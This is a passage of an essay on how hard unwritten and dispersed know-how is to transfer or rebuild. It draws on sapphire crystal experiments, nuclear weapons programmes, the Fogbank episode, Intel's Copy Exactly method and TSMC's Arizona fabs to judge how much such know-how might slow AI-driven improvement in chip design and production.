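In *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, Locke, Tobar and Ivanov describe experiments at the University of Western Australia, in Perth, that measured the effects of two of the tricks. They hung a crystal from wire loops of slightly different lengths, first with a clean surface and then with a thin layer of grease where the wire touched it.

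| Wire length (mm) | Q, clean surface | Q, with grease |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5 | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁷ |
| 36.5 | 2.0 × 10⁷ | 9.0 × 10⁷ |
| 37.5 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| 38.0 | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁷ |

With a clean surface, making the wire one millimetre shorter than the best length cut the measured Q to a fifth. A group that picked a slightly wrong length could have measured a Q similar to the old Western results and reasonably blamed its crystal. Locke and colleagues give an equation that predicts how the losses depend on length, and their measurements agreed with it. Someone with that equation and the table needs much less patience than Checkhov did, at least for this part of the work.

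By 2003, the Caltech physicists Willems and Busby could describe the method in a few lines. They write in *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting* (2003) that their wires were "mechanically polished and greased with lard". They measured Qs of at least 2 × 10⁸ in two 40-kilogram sapphires, even though one was partly pink and full of bubbles.

The long delay also probably didn't set the field back much, because room-temperature gravitational-wave detectors ended up not using sapphire mirrors. According to *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (2016), sapphire expands too much with heat, which adds another source of energy loss. This matters less at very low temperatures, and the Japanese detector KAGRA does use sapphire. The other detectors got by with a different material, and the objection's fifth premise has to rule out alternatives of this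 kind.

### Why the twenty years are misleading

The sapphire case is weak evidence that missing know-how can hold up competent people for twenty years. The Russian results went unmatched for that long, but Collins refers only to "some years of effort" in the West. Ties between Russian and Western scientists were also weak, first because of the Cold War and then because Russian science was short of money. Once the Moscow and Glasgow groups began exchanging visits, about three weeks of working together, spread over a year, were enough to get a Q above 10⁸. That was roughly twice the previous Western best but only about a quarter of Moscow's.

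In this case, the delay was years without access to someone who had the skill and about a year with it, though the two groups spent most of that year apart. Anyone arguing that tacit knowledge would slow AI self-improvement needs to explain which delay applies. A company working with its own engineers has the kind of access Glasgow had after 1998, but a company trying to copy an unwilling rival may lack it, as Glasgow did before then.

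Neither study can show how common such trouble is, because both leave out the many experiments that physicists copied from papers without difficulty. Both studies are also small: one covers seven British laboratories and their sources, and the other mostly covers two groups and a single measurement. Neither case was chosen at random. Collins says the laser was probably unusually suitable for making the point, because the field was so new that physicists had not learned the relevant skills during their training. The sapphire measurement attracted attention because people had failed to repeat it.

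### When people disagree about what success looks like

Both groups of learners had the big advantage of being able to tell when they were getting closer. A laser either works or doesn't, and a higher Q is better. They could therefore keep making changes until they succeeded, even without understanding why a change had helped.

Unlike with lasers, nobody could say which gravitational-wave detectors were working in the early 1970s, because physicists didn't agree on whether a working detector should detect anything. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, claimed to have detected the waves, and other physicists disputed it. Collins told Physics Today that the difficulty became clear in 1972, at the end of a tour of laboratories.

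Collins called this the *experimenters' regress*. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether the waves exist, but to know whether a detector is good, they need to know whether it gives the right result, which depends on whether the waves exist. More experiments can't settle the question by themselves, because each side can dismiss the other's as badly done. Collins told Physics Today that scientists get out of the regress by arguing until they broadly agree, for example that Weber had made mistakes in the statistical analysis.

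This is probably a minor problem in chip manufacturing because of electrical tests, but it could be a bigger one in research with no agreed way to measure improvement. Trial and error can't replace a teacher there, because the learner can't clearly tell which trials failed.

### The same question in psychology

Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, looked for the same difficulties in modern psychology. Psychology is a useful test because many psychologists have taken care to document their methods thoroughly since several high-profile results failed to replicate in the early 2010s. The researchers followed 16 Dutch projects funded to repeat important earlier studies. They interviewed the 16 project leaders and about 20 of their colleagues, observed the work in six projects, and collected about 200 documents.

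The replicators expected at first to follow a recipe, but many ended up contacting the original authors. One replicator, given the name Celine, thought the original paper was very good but said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. Even new protocols, written for several laboratories to follow, sometimes needed explaining. So the finding that documents leave out something necessary extends to a very different field, even when the writers tried hard to leave nothing out. Getting the missing information was often much easier than travelling to Moscow, though. A lab manager who coordinated several of these shared studies sorted out the unclear points by email and video call.

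Some skills did need practice or an example to copy. One research assistant had to learn to be cold enough to make volunteers feel stressed, and did so partly by imitating a supervisor. The supervisor also liked to put trainees through the procedure so they would know how it felt. Another researcher told an assistant to practise using an eye tracker on a roommate.

The psychologists also dealt with the experimenters' regress by agreeing in advance on what would count as success. In one project, 98% of participants had behaved as predicted in the original study. The team argued over whether the new study should need 75% or only 50%, and settled on 75%, partly because they thought reviewers would prefer it. Agreeing in advance helped, but it didn't prevent every dispute. In another project, the results met the agreed criteria at most but not all of the several laboratories involved, and the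 team then disagreed about whether the criteria had been too strict.

Brenninkmeijer and colleagues chose material for their article that was relevant to Collins's ideas, so the article can't show how often a lack of skill was the main obstacle. That would be hard to find out anyway, because when a replication fails in psychology, the new team may have missed something, or the original effect may have been a fluke. In one project, the original finding held up with the old method of analysis but not with a newer one that the replicators considered better. A laser that won't work is stronger evidence of missing know-how, because the same design has already worked in someone else's laboratory.

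## Losing know-how and rebuilding it without a teacher

The Glasgow physicists had someone to show them what to do. An AI system cut off from human experts, perhaps because a rival firm employed them all, would have to recover the same know-how through its own trials. This would be reinvention rather than copying, because the system would have no one else's instructions or example to follow. A reinventor may know what the finished product should do, and may even have drawings of it, but has to find out how to make it. Reinvention can be quick, as it was for the laser groups that nearly matched the Canadian inventors, but the best-known cases, which come from nuclear weapons programmes, took years.

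### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In a 1995 article that also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could in a sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Explicit knowledge is very hard to lose once many libraries hold it, but tacit knowledge lasts only as long as people practise it and teach their successors. If everyone stopped designing and making the weapons for about two generations, the last people with the skill would die, and anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent them, even with a full archive of documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this would be possible but would take considerable effort, perhaps enough for other countries to notice in time.

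Their first evidence is how badly the original inventors underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory allowed for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from extra work that managers moved to the site, but much of it came from practical engineering that had looked easy.

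That is a good reason to distrust physicists' estimates of engineering work, but it is weak evidence about tacit knowledge. Nobody had built such a weapon before, so the staff at Los Alamos were mostly discovering facts that no expert could have taught them.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers said that even their best computer programs only approximated reality, and that they relied on judgement gained from working with senior colleagues and seeing test results. They had a motive to say so, since many opposed a ban on testing. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

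### How long the later programmes took

Third, MacKenzie and Spinardi found that other countries' later programmes all seem to have taken longer than the first, where their dates could be established.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Help with weapon design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None from an earlier programme |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen documents, but no contact with the American designers |
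| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known contact with a successful design team |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Very little, though Soviet experts trained thousands of its nuclear engineers |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow at Los Alamos. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but the job eventually took many times that number. Khariton later said that the documents had not substantially reduced the experimental work, although they gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

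Britain's experience is more surprising, because Britain had Los Alamos veterans as well as documents. They wrote a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. But none of them had worked on every part of the project, and they could know what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. In 1944 planners had expected a post-war atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them on weapons.

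But some of the British delay had other causes. Government bodies with different priorities were slow to release skilled staff, and the programme had less money for producing its materials. The British had also left their written records in America, so they had to repeat experiments to recover the numbers in them. Having the records would have prevented that repetition, so it should not be attributed to missing tacit knowledge.

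A bigger difficulty is that nearly all of these countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material. In the United States, the workforce that built the plutonium reactors peaked at 45,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that they cannot tell how long the design work alone would have taken, and they reject any conclusion of the form "it takes x months or years". *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats a weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, of which tacit knowledge is only one part. That seems a better description of what these countries had to rebuild, but it makes estimating how much of the time was due to missing know-how even harder.

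The next step went faster for most of them. The United States took seven years from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter more for the first step than for later ones. Another possible reason is that by then each country had trained staff, working laboratories and experience of testing. If either explanation is right, much of the delay from starting without a teacher seems to occur once rather than recur in full at every stage.

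*The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article by Dennis in a CIA journal, adds a case from inside the United States. A second weapons laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952, with access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests failed badly, and none succeeded until 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried something different from Los Alamos, so ambition may have caused the failures as much as inexperience did. The foreign programmes, which were generally more cautious, all seem to have succeeded at their first test. Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper", and this record does not support a much stronger claim.

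### Three physicists and the open literature

A secret American project suggests that at least the design stage of reinvention takes surprisingly little labour. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute, published declassified records of the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory ran to test whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon from public information. In spring 1964 the laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with recent doctorates and no background in weapons. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

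The managers expected the work to take a year. It took three, but the physicists worked part-time and spent only about three person-years on it. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give hints through facial expressions. When they finished, a Livermore weapons designer told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

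So capable newcomers could use published sources to work out a design that experts thought would work, but they never had to make any of it. The experiment assumed that their imaginary country already had a laboratory and a production complex, and a cost estimate added a reactor and processing plants with several hundred employees. The experiment therefore left out most of what had given the Soviet and British teams trouble.

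The three also had more help than the rules suggest. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. This let the physicists learn by trial and error without building the apparatus. A country without experienced bomb designers would have had to run the real test. According to the State Department official Robert Fulton's *Briefing on Nth Country Study* (1967), the three could also have calculations run on Livermore's computers.

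James Frank, who edited the project's report, put the physicists in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Nautilus concludes that the real limit on a new nuclear power was getting the material, not scientific know-how. That may be right about the science, but the experiment did not test manufacturing know-how.

AI systems are good at reading published papers and doing calculations, and three person-years is a small amount of work for a large number of them. If the experiment is any guide, unwritten know-how should slow the chip-design loop much less than the chip-production loop.

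### Relearning how to make Fogbank

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had to recover lost know-how for making Fogbank, a classified material used in some American warheads. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the NNSA had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had since left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

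In 2000 the NNSA began a programme to refurbish a warhead that needed Fogbank. It recognised the risk and made a sensible plan. A new plant would open in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Staff would practise in the pilot plant until then, and the agency would look into a substitute that was easier to make.

The NNSA then carried out little of this plan on time. The new plant opened about a year late, because the construction schedule was unrealistic and the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. Money for the pilot plant went to other programmes for a while. The NNSA also dropped the substitute at first, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that such assumptions are often wrong.

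In March 2007 the agency found problems in its final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort failed to fix them by the September deadline. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing the substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

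GAO mostly blames management and notes that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the whole programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reports that the NNSA had been making the material successfully since spring 2008, about two years after the plant opened. These dates support GAO's account, because they mean that relearning the process took roughly as long as the agency had planned, though staff had also done some earlier work in the pilot plant.

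The NNSA denies that it ever lost the recipe. In a reply reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency says it faced the normal difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch, made worse by retirements. An agency responsible for nuclear warheads has an obvious reason to prefer that account, but a new plant would have needed some time even with the old staff. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the agency only had to give the work some emphasis. That is probably too simple, since the emergency effort missed its first deadline. Still, two years is not long to recover a difficult process with few records and few of the people who had used it.

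### What sets the pace

In several of these programmes, skilled people were harder to get than documents. Dennis writes that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. Iraq had money, computers and a lot of Western equipment, but by 1991, after about fifteen years of work, it had not produced a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite an assessment that Iraq's great weakness was a lack of skilled personnel. However, an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also forced the programme onto a harder route.

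Countries that succeeded in building nuclear weapons usually had teachers for part of the work. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) finds that they almost always staffed their programmes with their own citizens, but often sent the first generation to foreign laboratories for training, much of it in peaceful nuclear technology. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. These programmes are therefore not clean examples of learning without a teacher. An AI system might start with less practical experience than these programmes had, even if it had read far more.

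But if an AI system could acquire such a skill at all, a shortage of skilled people would matter much less, because a company would only have to train one system.

Trials are harder to speed up. In 1958 the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years, and designers had to rely more on their computer programs. Some senior staff left, and weapons workers from that time told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their colleagues came to trust the programs too much. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons. However well it reasoned, an AI system that learned only from simulations could make the same kind of mistake if the simulations left out something important.

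Good simulations can still replace some trials. When the NNSA first considered a substitute for Fogbank, it could not show convincingly with its computer models that the substitute would work. By 2007 the models had improved enough to give the agency more confidence. But reliable simulations depend on trials. Dennis cites research finding that the United States ran 10% to 30% of its nuclear tests to check its computer programs rather than to try out a particular weapon.

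The number of trials needed depends partly on whether people know that the thing is possible. Dobson called this knowledge the big advantage that the three physicists had over the wartime scientists. Knowing that a bomb could be built also affected how governments spent money. Hiroshima persuaded the Soviet leadership to turn a modest research effort into a top priority, and Britain's test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb. An AI system rebuilding a rival's working chip process would have the same advantage, as national chip programmes do. To develop a process that nobody had yet made work, it would have to spread its trials over more approaches, some of which might never work.

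## Knowledge spread across an organisation, and moving a chip process between factories

Distributed knowledge is difficult to pass on because no single person or team holds all of it. Britain's bomb programme would still have had gaps in its knowledge even if its Los Alamos veterans had written down everything they knew, because none of them had worked on every part of the American project.

Distributed knowledge can cause trouble even when none of it is tacit. Suppose one team in a fab cleans wafers and another coats them with a thin film. The cleaning team's written procedure lets a clean wafer wait for up to six hours. The coating team's procedure works only on wafers cleaned within the past two hours, and its document says so. Either team could train a newcomer from its own document. But on busy days some wafers wait more than two hours and some chips fail, and neither team can see why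 because each knows only its own procedure.

Someone who read both documents together might find the problem in an afternoon, without working beside an expert. An AI system that could read every document in the plant would be well suited to this. It would have a harder time if the coating team kept to two hours out of habit and had never written that down, and harder still if nobody had noticed that waiting mattered. A real fab probably has all of these problems at once, so nobody can tell from a failed transfer alone which one caused it.

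### Facts that never reach the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of dispersed knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central economic planning. He wrote that the knowledge a planner needs "never exists in concentrated or integrated form". Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" rather than science. Examples include an idle machine, surplus material, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty.

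Most of Hayek's examples are easy to put into words. A shipping agent can describe the empty space on a ship in one sentence, but the ship may have sailed before a ministry has collected and compared all such reports. These facts are hard to use centrally because there are so many of them and they go out of date so quickly. Hayek also thought it was common knowledge in business that companies with the same technical facilities can have very different costs, because managers must constantly make small corrections to keep costs down.

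Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the people on the spot and let prices convey the little they need to know about everyone else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, mostly without knowing what caused the shortage. Prices are less useful for running a chip process. A fab's buyers can learn from a higher price that a gas is scarce, but not that the supplier has changed a filter and the gas is now ruining wafers.

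### How a plant remembers

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm keeps most of its practical knowledge in its routines, the regular ways its members do their jobs and respond to each other. They wrote that "organizations remember by doing". Workers have to know their own jobs and recognise the signals to do them, such as a written order, a gauge reading or a half-finished product arriving at the workstation. Nobody has to know anyone else's job or be able to describe how the whole plant works, and the work may be too complicated for any chief engineer to direct in detail.

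Some of this knowledge is useful only in combination. Nelson and Winter give the example of a crane operator who understands the hand signal for "down a little more". The operator and the person who knows when to give the signal need each other, so a rival that hired only one of them would get less than half of the skill.

Nelson and Winter thought that a firm copying its own plant had a great advantage over an outside imitator, because it can use the working plant as a template. New staff can watch the people who already do each job, or some of those people can move to the new site and leave trained successors behind. Nobody has to understand the whole, because each part of the knowledge moves separately, and if something goes wrong the staff can go back and look at the original. An outside imitator usually can't look at the original and has to fill the gaps by experiment. Nelson and Winter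 also expected the first few experienced people to make the most difference at a new plant, while the old plant could cover their absence fairly easily.

They did not expect perfect copies. They quote Michael Polanyi, who saw a new, imported machine for blowing lamp bulbs in Hungary fail for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an exact counterpart worked well in Germany. Polanyi does not give the cause, which could have been the operators' lack of skill or the local glass. Chip companies have kept much better records of this kind of failure.

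### Six hundred steps

A long process recipe leaves very little room for error at any one step. Suppose that each step either ruins a chip or leaves it good, and that the steps do this independently of each other. If a chip survives each step with probability p, the share of chips that survive n steps is

yield = pⁿ.

| Steps in the recipe | Yield if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time | Yield if each step succeeds 99.99% of the time | Pairs of steps |
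|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 55% | 94% | 179,700 |
| 2,000 | 14% | 82% | 1,999,000 |

If making a chip takes 600 steps and each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, almost half the chips fail. For 94% of chips to work, the plant has to cut the failure rate at each step from 0.1% to 0.01%. Real failures don't follow this calculation exactly, because defects tend to cluster and engineers can sometimes repair or work around them, but it explains why a new plant can lose money even when every step is nearly right.

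One bad step is also enough to lower the yield noticeably. If 599 steps succeed 99.99% of the time and one succeeds only 90% of the time, the yield is 85% instead of 94%. The engineers then have to find the step that caused the loss, partly by measuring wafers during the process.

The last column counts the pairs of steps that could affect each other, which for 600 steps is 600 × 599 ÷ 2. Most pairs surely don't interact in any way that matters, and engineers can rule out many from physics alone. But if one pair in a thousand did, a 600-step recipe would have about 180 interactions, many of them between steps that different teams look after. As chips became finer at Intel, the effects of air pressure and rinse-water temperature went from negligible to important. The length of a hose that cooled an electrode once had a catastrophic effect on the process. An engineer could easily leave the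 hose's length out of a description, just as they could with the length of the lead in Collins's lasers.

### How Intel caught up with Japan

In the 1970s Intel made chips that no other company could make, and charged enough for them to cover a lot of waste. Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, reports that Intel's yields were routinely between 10% and 20%, and that its machines were in use only about a fifth of the time. Japanese companies were much better at manufacturing, and in 1986 their average yield was about 75%, 15 percentage points above the American average for similar chips.

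Intel's managers were slow to accept this. The head of the company's Tokyo office kept reporting that Japanese production lines had higher yields. "Nobody believed him, including me," recalled Eugene Flath, who was in charge of component production. From autumn 1983 Intel engineers visited Japanese plants that wanted to make chips for Intel under contract, and found yields of around 90%. By mid-1984 Intel had doubled its own yields, but only to about 50%. Japanese companies then cut the price of one type of memory chip by 90% in nine months, and Intel lost $200 million in 1986.

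Craig Barrett, who took over Intel's fabs in January 1985, had engineers and managers spend long periods at the factories of Oki and Sanyo, two of the Japanese contractors, studying their production lines, equipment and operating procedures. In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), Barrett recalls that after about two years of visits, Intel concluded that the Japanese were applying ordinary engineering and statistical discipline and expecting more of their production lines, and that none of this was very sophisticated or secret.

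One lesson was about controlling dirt. Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, recalled that its engineers used to find a defect, prove that it reduced the yield, and only then remove the source. The Japanese companies cleaned everything, including the chemicals and the gas lines. This cost more, but they didn't have to find out which dirt mattered.

Intel's yields rose from roughly 50% in 1985 to more than 80% in 1992, and the share of time its machines were in use rose from 20% to 60%. Those seven years probably overstate how long the learning took, because Intel also had to rebuild its cleanrooms, automate its lines and buy more reliable machines. It also shut its oldest and least productive plants, which would raise the averages even if nobody learned anything. On the other hand, Intel had willing hosts, and several years of warnings had gone by before the long visits began.

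### Three factories that learned the same lessons separately

Intel also had trouble moving processes between its own factories, even though secrecy was not an obstacle and all the experts worked for the same company. Chipmakers name each generation of process after a size, which at the time was roughly the size of the smallest features on the chip. A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre.

At the 1.0-micron generation, Intel's first production factory was new and roughly matched the yields of the development line where engineers had created the process. By the end of the second year their yields had diverged, because the development line was working on yield while the factory was increasing output, though they eventually converged. The second and third factories already made other products, and their engineers changed the process and equipment to fit the methods they were used to. Their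 yields fell behind, and special task forces needed several months to catch up, by which time the first factory had improved further. Each factory was in effect learning the same things separately.

At the 0.8-micron generation, a reliability problem delayed the opening of a new factory and the launch of a new product by three months. The new factory took about a year to match the yields of the factory the process came from. Lécuyer writes that this usually took two years in this period.

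Much of this trouble came from deliberate changes. Barrett recalled that Intel had six plants that nominally used the same technology, but with different equipment and recipes, so that moving a product from one to another was "next to impossible". Plant engineers took pride in improving things and saw a transfer as a good chance to do so. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (1998), a review of the 1.0-micron generation, Intel engineer Gasser blames "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output. These delays are therefore weaker evidence that know-how is hard to move than they first appear, because the new factories were often trying to run a process that nobody had run before.

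### Copy Exactly

Intel's answer was a method called Copy Exactly. Lécuyer traces it to the late 1980s, when Intel moved the process for its 486 microprocessor from Oregon to Arizona, though Intel's engineers usually date it from the 0.5-micron generation a few years later. The method required engineers to copy everything that might affect the process, or how people ran it, down to the finest detail. Intel made exceptions only where copying was physically impossible, such as when a factory in Europe had a different electricity supply, or where a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit.

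Engineers looked for leeway in this. Some asked whether they could use a different pump, with fewer bends in the vacuum line, as long as the pressure was the same. The answer was no, because the two pumps might give the same result under good conditions, but nobody could guarantee that they would still do so once the equipment aged or conditions changed.

The new factory then had to match the original at four levels, in this order:

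1. The physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures, pressures and electrical power. This included the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them.
2. The result of each process step, such as the thickness, composition or electrical resistance of a film.
3. The behaviour of small test structures that depend on several steps together, such as a capacitor or a long, winding metal line.
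4. The characteristics of the finished chip.

Engineers used formal statistical tests at each level and moved on only when the factories matched. If they didn't match, the engineers had to find the cause, going back to the previous level if necessary. They were not allowed to cancel out the difference by adjusting something else.

This ban is the least obvious part of the method. Suppose a film comes out 2% too thin in the new factory. An engineer could match the thickness by running the machine 2% longer. But the wafer would also spend longer at a high temperature, which might alter a layer underneath in a way that nobody measures until the finished chip fails. Whatever made the film thin would also remain, and might affect something else.

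Anyone could still propose an improvement to a central committee, and if the committee agreed, all the factories made the change together, normally within a week. Engineers from the development line and the new factory inspected both sites and wrote up every difference they found, with a plan for removing it.

Many engineers hated this. Lécuyer reports that they complained of being judged on how well they copied, and that some resigned. When Barrett announced the plan to 21 senior manufacturing managers, many of whom stood to lose their independence, one asked whether they would get to vote. Barrett said yes, but added, "I have 22 votes." Nelson and Winter had described a firm's routines as partly a truce between people with different interests, which may be why Barrett had to use his authority to impose even a common recipe.

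At the 0.5-micron generation, two new Intel factories matched the yields of the development line, and all three then improved together. By the 0.25-micron generation, new factories routinely matched the development line's yields with their first trial wafers, so Intel was confident enough to start making chips in quantity immediately.

Copying also made faults easier to find. During the 0.5-micron transfers, engineers noticed a subtle problem in the chips' fine metal lines. Since nearly everything else was identical, they only had to check the few known exceptions and look for copying errors. This left two possible causes, and within a week a simple experiment traced the problem to a typing mistake made when entering a recipe. Intel's engineers thought finding the mistake would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

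These are Intel's own figures, and Copy Exactly probably wasn't the only cause of the improvement, since the company was installing cleaner and more automated plants in the same years. High yields were also possible without Copy Exactly. Lécuyer notes that Japanese companies, whose yields Intel was trying to match, had different processes at each plant.

### Copying what nobody understands

Copy Exactly works without anyone knowing which details matter, so it would have dealt with the unsuspected valve in the earlier example. This supports both sides of the argument about AI self-improvement.

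Intel specified the number of bends in a pipe, which it would hardly have done if its engineers had known which bends were harmless. This supports the claim that a fab depends on things its staff could not tell anyone. An AI system that had read every manual and interviewed every engineer in Oregon would still have missed some of what made the Oregon plant work. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 65 nm yields already at 90 nm level* reports that staff in Arizona spent weeks trying to reproduce Oregon's air, because a difference in humidity alone could change the yield substantially. The plant's co-manager was happy to get about 90% of the way to an identical environment.

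But this ignorance hardly slowed Intel down once it had the right method. The new factories matched the old ones from the first wafers. If know-how could move only through long apprenticeship or repeated trial and error, they should have needed many months, as new factories had at 0.8 micron. Intel still relied on personal contact, since engineers from both sites inspected each other's lines, but much of the work was careful measuring and buying the same equipment, which people can write instructions for.

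The method has two important limits. First, it needs an original that already works, an owner who allows close inspection, and suppliers who still sell the same machines. Intel had all three when it copied its own process, but a company copying a rival's process might have none.

Second, a copied process is no better than the original. Intel's engineers warned against using Copy Exactly to develop new processes, because its discipline would stifle the creativity that development requires. In the chip-production loop, Copy Exactly could therefore help AI systems or their owners build more fabs of an existing kind, but they would have to find better processes through learning cycles on real wafers.

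Even so, Intel seems to have become faster at that as well. Tom's Hardware gives the company's figures for how long each process took to reach the same level of maturity: 38 months for the 180-nanometre process, 30 for the 130-nanometre, 26 for the 90-nanometre and 20 for the 65-nanometre. Intel chose the measure and had an interest in showing a flattering trend. But if the figures are roughly right, the time fell by almost half while the processes became more complicated, which would not happen if each generation needed a fixed amount of trial and error.

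### TSMC in Arizona

The most closely watched recent transfer is TSMC's move to Phoenix, Arizona. The company started building its first fab there in April 2021. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors on the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) that too few workers had the specialised skills to install equipment in a chip factory, and that production would slip to 2025. He said TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers "for a short period of time".

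That delay was at least partly due to missing know-how, and TSMC used the usual remedy of sending people who had it. But the missing skill was in fitting out a factory. Once the machines were in place, the process itself seems to have moved quickly. According to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024), the fab began making trial wafers in April 2024 with a 4-nanometre process, and the chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the yield as very good. (Names like "4-nanometre" are now labels for a generation and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

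In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, head of TSMC's American business, said the Arizona plant's yield was about 4 percentage points higher than that of comparable plants in Taiwan, as TrendForce's *TSMC's First Plant in Arizona Achieves Early Chip Production Yields* (2024) reports. According to TrendForce, high-volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, earlier than Liu had forecast, and Wei later called the yields comparable to Taiwan's.

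The 4-point lead deserves some caution because Cassidy did not give the yields themselves, and it isn't clear which plants counted as comparable or how long they had been running. TSMC was also waiting for the American government to finalise $6.6 billion in grants. Wei's word "comparable" is the safer claim, and customers who bought the chips would probably have noticed if it had been badly wrong.

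About three years passed between the start of construction and the first trial wafers, but high-volume production followed only six to eight months later. If TSMC's unwritten knowledge of the 4-nanometre process had been very hard to move, the second period should have been longer than the first.

Some delays in Arizona have causes other than missing know-how, and would remain even if everyone there knew everything that TSMC's staff in Taiwan know. Building permits would take just as long, and there would still be too few applicants. Morales (2026), in *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall*, reports that American chipmakers may be short of up to 157,000 engineers and technicians by 2030, and that only 3% of the country's engineering graduates go into the industry. This is mainly a recruitment problem, although new recruits will need experienced colleagues to learn from. Running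 a company across several countries is a separate difficulty. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*, reports that one of TSMC's two chief operating officers sees a gap there.

Higher costs are also poor evidence of missing know-how. In 2023 TSMC said its overseas fabs cost more at first because they were smaller, everything in the supply chain was more expensive, and the local network of chip-industry suppliers was less developed than in Taiwan. Only the last reason has much to do with distributed knowledge, since in Taiwan the firms around a fab hold some of the knowledge that makes it run well. On its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC forecast that new overseas fabs would lower its gross margin by 2% to 3% at first and by 3% to 4% later, as it builds more of them. Hayek's remark about equal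 facilities and unequal costs fits a fab that matches Taiwan's yields at higher cost. Still, the first Arizona fab was contributing to profits by July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

The second fab's lag behind Taiwan reflects a business decision more than a slow transfer. Chen reports that TSMC planned to start moving equipment in during the last quarter of 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the target for making 3-nanometre chips there in volume. TSMC was already doing so in Taiwan by July 2023, so Arizona will be at least four years behind. But for most of that time, Arizona had no finished factory to receive the process. TSMC's schedule allows about 7 to 14 months between the arrival of the first equipment and volume production, which includes time for installing and adjusting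 the machines as well as any learning.

Developing a new process takes much longer. Wei told investors in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity and increase output, and that there are "no shortcuts". TSMC plans to put A14 into volume production in 2028. The five-to-seven-year figure covers research, construction and learning together, so it doesn't isolate the time lost to unwritten know-how. But it suggests that, for a company with a working plant to copy, most of the wait comes before there is a finished process to move.

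## What stolen chip secrets have and have not conveyed

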